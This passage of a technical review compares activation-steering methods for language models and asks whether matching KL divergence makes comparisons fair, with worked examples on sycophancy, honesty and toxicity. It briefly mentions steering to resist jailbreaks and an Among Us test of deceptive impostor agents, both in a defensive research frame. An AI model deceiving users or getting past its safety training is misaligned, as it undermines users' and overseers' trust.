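The activation at (7, 0) is already beyond the boundary, so the formula pulls it back. But the other two activations on that line also end up at the far edge of the usual range instead of near its centre, so the method is less cautious than its name suggests. For (1, 6), no coefficient brings the activation inside the boundary, so the formula picks the nearest point on its path.

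Another weakness is that the boundary comes from the last token of each prompt, while the method also steers reply tokens. Activation norms can differ a lot between prompt and reply tokens, as in the Qwen figures above, so a range estimated from prompts may not suit the reply.

Vogels and colleagues tested six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their open-ended tasks covered refusal, hallucination and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now over a larger one later). The score is the share of previously unsuccessful answers that steering corrected, and is negative if steering did more harm than good. The table averages their results over the six models. MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues, steers a token only when it lies on the wrong side of a calibrated threshold.

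| Method | Refusal: score | Refusal: perplexity | Other two tasks: score | Other two tasks: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0.39 | 4.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition, α = 1 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition, α = 1.5 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 0.07 | 3.9 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 14.5 | 0.38 | 4.2 |

On refusal, the fixed coefficient of 1 produced nearly the same score as In-Distribution Steering, with lower perplexity. This is the closest the study comes to a comparison at equal trait strength, and it favours the fixed vector. On the other two tasks, the fixed vector had almost no effect, so its low perplexity there doesn't count as an advantage.

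Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients, so their fixed-coefficient steering may have been too weak. For myopic reward on Gemma 2 2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.33 with In-Distribution Steering, compared with 0.08 with contrastive activation addition at α = 1. They didn't match the methods on trait strength or KL divergence.

MERA matches In-Distribution Steering on hallucination and myopic reward but fails badly on refusal. Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on text messages labelled as spam or not spam, which may explain the failure. Their own method, In-Distribution Steering, worked on all three tasks with the same settings. This is good evidence that it needs less tuning, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned fixed vector.

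The method needs no extra forward passes. It does require labelled prompts and a PCA at every candidate layer before use, and a projection and a short calculation for each token at each steered layer during generation.

### Learning when to steer

For a trait the user wants to remove, a classifier can decide which tokens need steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train one for each layer to separate unwanted text from neutral text. Its output, h, lies between 0 and 1, and for a method that adds a vector, the steered activation becomes

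t + h(t)λv

where t is the token's activation and λ is an overall strength. With λ = 2, a token that looks toxic might have h = 0.95 and get an effective α of 1.9, while a neutral token with h = 0.03 gets 0.06. The classifier is a gate that can go on top of almost any steering method.

They train the gate on the average activation of each sentence, because a label for the whole sentence doesn't show which words make it toxic. During generation, they apply the gate to single tokens. The training set is small, with 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences for the gate, plus 32 non-toxic sentences as the target for steering.

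The table shows the percentage of toxic completions on prompts designed to provoke them. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

| Model | Unsteered | MERA | Fixed vector | Fixed vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
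| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

MERA performs respectably here, which supports the suspicion that poor calibration caused its failure on refusal. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also plotted toxicity against perplexity and MMLU accuracy over a range of strengths. At any given level of toxicity, the gated methods did less damage on both measures. Comparing methods at equal trait strength is much more convincing than comparing them at one or two arbitrary coefficients, although KL divergence may still differ between the methods.

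However, both measures of damage use ordinary text, on which the gate is trained to stay nearly closed, so they don't show whether completions remain coherent where the gate opens. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given an unrelated prompt about an old man in a forest, the model continued the story with the gated vector, but produced a remark about computer code with the ungated vector at half the strength. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, however, the model became incoherent even with the gated vector, writing that the monkey "lives in the file".

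The gate takes little compute to run. It uses 2d + 2 arithmetic operations per token at each layer, where d is the length of the activation, or about 3,200 operations when d is 1,600. The user also has to supply neutral examples. For sycophancy, these would need to be chosen carefully, because if every unwanted example contained praise and no neutral one did, the gate would open for deserved praise as well as flattery.

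### Steering only where the trait is lacking

Herbster and colleagues use a token's position along the trait direction to decide whether to steer it and how far. They use two adaptive rules, which move the token either to a target position or to its mirror image. Both rules act only if the token is on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary.

In the earlier example, the boundary was at 6 and the honest average at 10. A token at 6.1 stays where it is under both rules. A token at 5.9 moves to 10 under the target rule with α = 0, but only to 6.1 under the mirror rule with α = 1. The target rule therefore moves two nearly identical tokens far apart, while the mirror rule's correction grows with a token's distance below the boundary.

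This difference probably explains why steering for honesty with the target rule lowered Llama 3.3 70B's scores on capability benchmarks. In that model, activations on ordinary text lie near or below the honesty boundary, even though the text isn't dishonest, and the target rule pushed many of them well into the honest range. The mirror rule preserved capability best. The target rule didn't have this problem with compassion or on Qwen3.6 27B.

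The researchers gave both models system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to counteract those instructions. On Llama, fixed addition and the two selective rules reached honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. Compassion scores were about 71 to 78, with coherence of about 87 to 95. The 90% coherence floor described earlier set the same limit on damage for each method, but it did not equalise their trait strength or KL divergence.

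On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, the target rule raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5%. The target rule also lost more capability, so part of its lead may come from stronger steering. In Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive the other players, steering only the impostors with the honesty vector raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. These results compare steering with no steering, so they are stronger evidence that the vector works than that steering selectively helps.

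Both rules need only a projection onto the trait direction for each token, with no extra forward pass. The boundary is harder to get right because it comes from honest and dishonest replies, and the Llama result shows that it can misclassify text that is neither.

### Steering a few attention heads

An alternative is to steer every token but change less of the model. An attention block has several parallel heads and adds the sum of their outputs to the residual stream. *Steering at the Source* argues that steering the residual stream harms coherence because it also amplifies unrelated information, and that steering only the heads that produce a persona should harm it less.

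To find the heads, the researchers extracted persona vectors at the inputs and outputs of every attention block and feed-forward network. The persona direction in the residual stream turned sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then stayed stable. Steering the attention output at those layers strengthened the personas substantially, while steering the output of the feed-forward networks had little effect.

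They then scored each head in the chosen layer. Let c(i) be the difference that head i contributes to the persona vector at the attention output, and let C be the sum of these contributions. The score is the dot product

s(i) = c(i) · C

The scores add up to C · C, the squared length of the whole vector, so each score can be read as a share of the total. For example, if three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), then C is (4, 3) and the scores are 15, 7 and 3, or 60%, 28% and 12% of 25. In both real models, three heads stood out for all the personas, which included evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour. Steering these heads greatly increased trait scores.

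The researchers plotted trait scores against coherence to compare the three heads with the residual stream, the whole attention output and the feed-forward output. They report that steering the heads strengthened the persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. Coherence can again be compared at equal trait scores, and these results are more relevant to personality than the toxicity results. The study didn't match KL divergence.

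Its choice to measure damage by coherence also matters, because a method that preserves MMLU accuracy could still produce unusable replies. Under ordinary steering of the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

The trait score is less convincing. *Steering at the Source* calls these components "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly change style and have little effect on facts or instruction-following. They might therefore control only the flattering tone of sycophancy, which is another reason to test the steered model on false claims.

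Steering selected heads adds no forward passes during generation, but the search for those heads has to be repeated for each new model. The right layer can also depend on the trait. In Qwen, hallucination was strongest at layer 19 instead of layer 20.

### Training the model before steering it

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced KL-then-steer, which, unlike the methods so far, changes the model's weights before steering. The researchers add the steering vector while the model processes harmless requests, and train the model to minimise the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the unsteered model. They then steer the trained model, hoping that the vector still works on the inputs where they want it to.

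KL-then-steer reduces steering's effect only where the trait isn't wanted, whereas a KL target fixes the average effect. KL-then-steer was designed for systems that use a classifier to spot suspicious requests and steer only on those. If the classifier flags a harmless request, steering should do little damage.

In the main experiment, Stickland and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They report that their best method prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original model, while staying almost as helpful on harmless requests. They also used steering to reduce a form of sycophancy in which the trained model accepts wrong answers suggested by a user. The main comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't hold trait strength or KL divergence equal. The method requires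 a round of fine-tuning, and the user has to store and test a changed model.

Training of this kind makes the choice of calibration texts especially important. If a researcher sets α by measuring KL divergence on harmless requests, where the training has reduced it, the search would return a larger α to reach the same target. Steering on other requests could then be far stronger than intended. A gate that stays closed on neutral text creates the same problem without changing the weights.

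## What a comparison at equal KL divergence shows

Suppose two sycophancy vectors each move a model's output by an average of 0.05 nats per token, and one produces a trait score of 60 and the other 45. It is tempting to call the first vector better. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers should compare steering methods at equal disturbance to the model.
2. KL divergence from the unsteered model measures disturbance.
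3. Therefore, the method that produces more of the trait at equal KL divergence is better.

The first premise is reasonable, although there are other fair ways to compare methods. The second is only partly true, and the conclusion can be wrong because of what the average leaves out.

### The case for matching

If two methods are not matched on KL divergence, a comparison can mostly reflect how strongly each method is applied. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96, across 27 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, between the length of a steering vector and the KL divergence it caused on unrelated prompts. At the same multiplier, the longer of two unscaled vectors will therefore tend to cause more side effects just because it is longer.

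The same paper divides the gain in the target's probability by this KL divergence and calls the result efficiency. This measure favours weak steering, so methods still need to be matched on KL divergence. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the KL divergence in proportion to α². If α = 1 gives a gain of 0.04 and a KL divergence of 0.004, the efficiency is 10. Doubling α raises the gain to 0.08 and the KL divergence to 0.016, so the efficiency falls to 5, although the vector is the same. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) divides KL divergence by the size of the effect instead, so weak steering again looks better. Dividing the gain by the square root of the KL divergence would remove this bias for small α. Comparing methods at a common KL target also works when steering is stronger.

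Kaneko and colleagues compared steering methods at equal KL divergence for sentiment and truthfulness. Their method, sparse-to-sparse feature learning (S2S), trains the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next. They tested it against seven other sparse-feature methods on eight base models of up to about 2 billion parameters, using the search protocol described earlier and a main KL target of 0.05 nats per token.

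The sentiment score is the average change in a classifier's probability that a continuation is positive, taken over steering in both directions. The truthfulness score is the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The table shows the scores for four of the models, next to those of the best rival on each task.

| Model | Sentiment: S2S | Sentiment: best rival | Truthfulness: S2S | Truthfulness: best rival |
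|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.498 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.550 | 0.471 |

S2S came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, losing only on sentiment in Pythia-160M. In 12 of them, its lead over every other method was statistically significant across five training runs, after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking was the same at 0.01 and 0.10 nats per token. A comparison at a single target could be misleading, because one method can lead at a low KL divergence and another at a high one.

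These results are good evidence that S2S produces larger gains than the other sparse methods for the same change in output. Its lead on sentiment is modest, at about 2 percentage points on Gemma. The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large. A score of 0.550 means that accuracy rose by 55 percentage points, but the paper doesn't report the accuracies before and after.

Gains of this size are possible at a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token, which by the small-α law corresponds to logit shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If steering shifted every token of a ten-token answer by that much in the right direction, the answer would become about 24 times as likely. But steering would have to favour true answers very consistently to produce such gains, so an independent replication would be valuable.

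Kaneko and colleagues note that equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee that two methods change the meaning of the text equally precisely, or that they change the activations in the same way. They also note that their tests cover only English and don't show how the methods perform on long texts, adversarial prompts or data unlike their test sets. The comparison also leaves out system prompts and plain mean-difference vectors, so it doesn't show whether S2S would beat either.

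The comparison also measures steering KL divergence from a model that already differs from the original. Inserting the sparse features at every layer of GPT-2 Large, without any steering, produced a KL divergence from the original of 0.083 for S2S and 0.137 for the transcoder, a rival method. Both exceed the steering target of 0.05. Methods with equal steering KL are therefore not equally far from the original model, though counting this shift would probably strengthen S2S's lead over the transcoder.

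### Equal KL divergence, different text

The formula for KL divergence uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish a sycophantic word from an irrelevant one. Suppose the next token can be a trait word, a neutral word or an off-topic word, and two vectors change the probabilities as follows:

| Token | Unsteered | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait word | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Neutral word | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
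| Off-topic word | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In both cases, KL(P‖Q) is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.0745 nats

Only vector A makes the trait more likely. Reversing the order of the distributions doesn't distinguish the vectors, because KL(Q‖P) is 0.094 for both. So reporting a KL divergence of 0.0745 as the "strength" of a sycophancy vector doesn't show that the vector affects sycophancy. The full argument also uses the trait score, which would correctly favour vector A, so this example doesn't refute it.

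Averaging over positions is a more serious problem. A low mean can hide a few nonsense tokens, as in the earlier example, or a reversal of meaning. Suppose a 20-token reply includes "Dessert is not a balanced diet", and a vector's only effect is to lower the probability of "not" from 0.98 to 0.33. The KL divergence is then about 1 nat at that position and 0.05 on average, but the vector reverses the advice in two replies out of three. Another vector with the same mean might only make the tone slightly warmer.

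Calibration on fixed texts can also miss the loops mentioned earlier, where the KL divergence can be much higher. Suppose a vector gives the model a 2% chance at each ordinary position of starting a loop of "Great!", which the unsteered model almost never does. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats. Once in the loop, the steered model continues it with probability 0.95, compared with 0.3 for the unsteered model, so the KL divergence there is 1.5 nats.

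With teacher forcing on the unsteered model's replies, the loop almost never appears, so the measured mean KL divergence is 0.02. When the steered model writes freely, on average about a fifth of its first 50 tokens are part of the loop, and the mean rises to 0.33. Another vector with a teacher-forced mean of 0.02 might never cause a loop. If the two vectors were compared at that value, the looping one could score higher, because a sentiment classifier would probably rate a string of "Great!" as very positive.

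Kaneko and colleagues' sentiment test could have this problem. They set α on fixed sentences but scored text that the steered model wrote freely, and they report no coherence score for that text. Their truthfulness test is less vulnerable to it because the model only scores fixed answers.

### Separating on-target from off-target change

KL divergence would measure damage better if it excluded the change the researcher wanted. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give an exact way to separate that change from any others in a single next-token prediction. They assume that the relevant words come in pairs that differ only in the target concept. For example, "father" and "mother" differ only in gender, while "friend" belongs to no pair.

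For sycophancy, suppose the model is describing a user's poem and the pairs are "weak" and "strong", and "dull" and "vivid". The word "long" is neutral. If the split between critical and praising words is the same in every pair, then

KL(P‖Q) = m · KL(P_W‖Q_W) + KL(P_Z‖Q_Z)

Here m is the total unsteered probability of the paired words. W is the choice between criticism and praise, and Z is the choice between pairs and neutral words, ignoring which member of a pair the model uses. The first term is on-target change and the second is off-target change.

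The table shows two invented vectors with the same total KL divergence of 0.44 nats.

| | Unsteered | Clean vector | Leaky vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| strong | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.159 |
| dull | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| vivid | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.159 |
| long | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Praise as a share of paired words | 25% | 75% | 64% |
| On-target KL | | 0.44 | 0.25 |
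| Off-target KL | | 0 | 0.19 |

The leaky vector shifts probability to "long", which has nothing to do with praise, so at the same total KL divergence, less of its effect is on the trait.

The argument for matching works in this setting. Because m comes from the unsteered model, it is the same for every vector. A vector that raises the share of praise more has a larger on-target term, so at equal total KL divergence its off-target term must be smaller. With KL(Q‖P), m would come from the steered model and vary between vectors, so more of the trait would no longer imply less off-target change.

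The guarantee no longer holds once results are averaged over positions. Suppose two positions both have m = 0.8 and start with a 25% share of praise. One vector raises the share to 75% at the first position and leaves the second alone, for a mean on-target KL divergence of 0.220 nats. Another raises it to 50% at both, for a mean of 0.105 nats. The average share of praise is 50% either way. The second vector could therefore cause 0.115 nats more unrelated change than the first and still match it on both trait and total KL divergence. With slightly less unrelated change than that and slightly more praise, it would win the comparison despite causing more unrelated change than the first.

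The pairing assumption also fits real traits poorly. "Brilliant" has no obvious critical partner, and sycophancy can take the form of a whole argument for a bad diet rather than a choice of adjective.

Park and colleagues used the same theory to design a steering method. Ordinary steering adds the concept direction β to the activation just before the output matrix. Their method, dual steering, instead moves the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by their probabilities, in the direction β. To do this, it takes many small steps v, each of which solves

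(C + aI)v = β

C is the covariance matrix of the tokens' output vectors under the current probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and a is a small constant that keeps the equation solvable. In directions where C is large, a small movement changes the output a lot, so the step is shorter.

They prove that if a linear classifier captures the concept exactly, dual steering reaches a given classifier reading with the smallest possible KL(P‖Q), provided a minimum exists. If the words also pair up as described, dual steering minimises off-target change too.

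They tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, using more than 300 pairs of words for changes such as base verb to past tense and English to French, and on MetaCLIP 2, which matches images to captions. They compared dual steering with ordinary steering at equal probability of the target concept instead of at equal KL divergence. Both methods could raise this probability to nearly 1, but dual steering caused less off-target KL divergence, kept more probability on the paired words and changed the ranking of unrelated outputs less. In one example, the aim was to replace "maintain" and "operate" with "maintains" and "operates". Partway through, ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it mostly between the paired words.

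Ordinary steering also preserved off-target probabilities well in some cases, often when the direction was a plain mean difference. Adding that direction tended to keep the total probability of the paired words steady. This is reassuring for trait vectors, since most are mean differences, but the ranking of unrelated outputs could still change.

The experiments don't show that dual steering would help with personality traits. They cover only the final layer, whereas trait steering usually acts on the model's middle layers. The target concepts also have convenient word pairs. Park and colleagues found that their classifiers didn't meet the theorem's requirement exactly. At a given classifier reading, dual steering usually produced a lower probability of the target concept than natural text did.

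Without word pairs, a researcher can approximate off-target change by measuring KL divergence on prompts where the trait is irrelevant, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* does. Matching vectors on that value would make the second premise more plausible, because making the model sycophantic when a user asks for praise would no longer count against a vector. This measurement would still miss unwanted changes within the sycophantic replies.

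### How much KL divergence a trait must cost

A convincing trait has to change the output, so some KL divergence is unavoidable. The minimum follows from a general rule that grouping outcomes together can't increase KL divergence. Suppose a judge sorts whole replies into sycophantic and not sycophantic. If the sycophantic share is p without steering and q with it, then the KL divergence over the whole reply is at least

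p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Raising the share from 10% to 80% therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 1.15 nats per reply. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, below the smallest of Kaneko and colleagues' three targets. A target of 0.05 allows 10 nats over the same reply, almost nine times the minimum, so the target does not by itself force a weak trait score.

Reaching the minimum would require making every sycophantic reply 8 times as likely and every other reply 0.22 times as likely, which leaves relative probabilities within each group unchanged. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* gives a formula for this kind of ideal distribution. The formula multiplies each reply's probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the reply's reward and λ sets how heavily KL divergence counts against reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a reward of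 1 for sycophantic replies and 0 for others, λ = 0.28 gives the factors in the example above.

The paper notes that steering generally can't reach this ideal, even with a separate vector at every position. A single trait vector is even more restricted, so its KL divergence will normally be higher than the ideal.

The minimum KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. If the unsteered model is sycophantic in 1 reply in 10,000, reaching 80% requires at least 1.6 nats for KL(P‖Q) but 6.9 for KL(Q‖P). With P first, the minimum for reaching 80% never exceeds ln 5 (about 1.6) nats, however rare the trait, but with Q first it keeps growing as the trait gets rarer. Using the same KL(Q‖P) target for every vector would therefore put vectors for rarer traits at a disadvantage.

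### A system prompt as a reference point

The theoretical minimum shows what is possible in principle, but a system prompt gives a more practical reference point. Most users who want a sycophantic or cheerful model could simply ask for one. A researcher could find out how much KL divergence this takes:

1. Generate replies with the unsteered model.
2. Run the model over those replies again with a system prompt that asks for the trait, and compute the mean KL divergence from the unsteered predictions at the reply tokens.
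3. Generate new replies with that system prompt, and score their trait strength and coherence.
4. Steer without that system prompt, with α set to give the same KL divergence, and score those replies in the same way.

As before, every run needs the same chat template.

Suppose the prompt produces a KL divergence of 0.12 nats per token and a trait score of 80. A vector that scores 50 at the same KL divergence is a poor substitute for the prompt, while one that scores 80 at 0.06 nats per token achieves the same result with half the divergence. Without the prompt as a baseline, a reader can't tell whether 0.12 is a lot for this trait and model.

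The prompted model can also help distinguish vectors A and B. Suppose it gives the trait word, neutral word and off-topic word probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The KL divergence from this distribution is 0.007 nats to vector A's and 0.190 nats to vector B's. The two vectors are equally far from the unsteered model, but A is much closer to the prompted model.

Comparing individual tokens as well as averages is useful because a prompt and a fixed vector with the same mean KL divergence could spread their effects differently across a reply. Heyman and Vandeputte ran Llama 3.2 3B over the same replies with and without a prompt for sycophancy, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at layer 16. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They saw similar patterns for other attributes and models. They measured activations rather than KL divergence,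 but a prompt's KL divergence is probably concentrated at a few tokens too.

A prompt is an imperfect standard because different wordings will give different KL divergences, and a prompt for sycophancy may also make replies longer. For some traits, prompting may fail altogether. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) observes that prompts often can't fully override a model's existing tendencies, especially for behaviour far from its training data. The paper controls the strength of a system prompt by contrasting the model's predictions under two prompts. Varying this strength could give a curve of trait scores against KL divergence for prompting, instead of a single point. This is a proposal, and the personality-steering studies described earlier don't report such a curve.

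### Tuning each method to its best score

A researcher can also compare methods by giving each one its own best coefficient instead of matching them on KL divergence. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AXBENCH* for 500 concepts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They generated replies to ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

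Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each method and concept, then reported the score at that strength on the other half. The table shows some of the average scores. Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) is their own method, which trains a vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

| Method | Overall score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
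| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly outperformed steering. A poorly chosen coefficient is unlikely to explain the gap, because each steering method was tried at 14 coefficients. However, the choice among them is noisy because it was based on only five instructions.

The mean-difference vectors may also have been weakened by picking up GPT-4o mini's writing style, since GPT-4o mini wrote the training replies that contained the concept, while the model being steered wrote those that didn't. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words rather than higher-level ideas. The results are therefore a poor guide to personality traits, for which Bas and Novak found steering and prompting about equally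 strong.

Tuning each method and matching KL divergence can favour different vectors. Suppose two sycophancy vectors give these results:

| | Vector C | Vector D |
|---|---|---|
| Trait score at 0.05 nats | 40 | 30 |
| Trait score at the best setting | 55 | 80 |
| Coherence at the best setting | 85 | 85 |
| KL divergence at the best setting | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Vector C is better at 0.05 nats, but D is better when each is used at its best coefficient. D is the better choice for someone who wants a strongly sycophantic model, perhaps to test how users respond to flattery. Its KL divergence of 0.30 nats is acceptable if the replies are coherent and the model still works on other tasks. Someone studying which direction produces the trait with the least overall change has more reason to choose C.

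Researchers can also hold the trait constant, as Park and colleagues do, or hold a measure of quality constant. Wu and colleagues' plots allow the latter kind of comparison. At any given relevance score, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept more strongly than the other steering methods. Each approach suits a different question:

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Equal KL divergence | Which method produces the most trait for a given change in next-token probabilities? |
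| Equal trait strength | Which method causes the least unwanted change for the same amount of trait? |
| Equal coherence | Which method produces the most trait at an acceptable quality? |
| Best score for each method | Which method works best after tuning, given this judge and this way of combining scores? |

One set of runs is enough for all four. If a researcher records the trait score, coherence and KL divergence at every α on the grid, readers can compare the curves at whichever point they choose. If both vectors' trait curves rise throughout and one lies above the other at every KL divergence, the vector with the higher curve also needs less KL divergence for any trait score that both can reach. If the curves cross, which vector does better depends on the target, and readers can't see this in a paper that reports results only at 0.05 nats.
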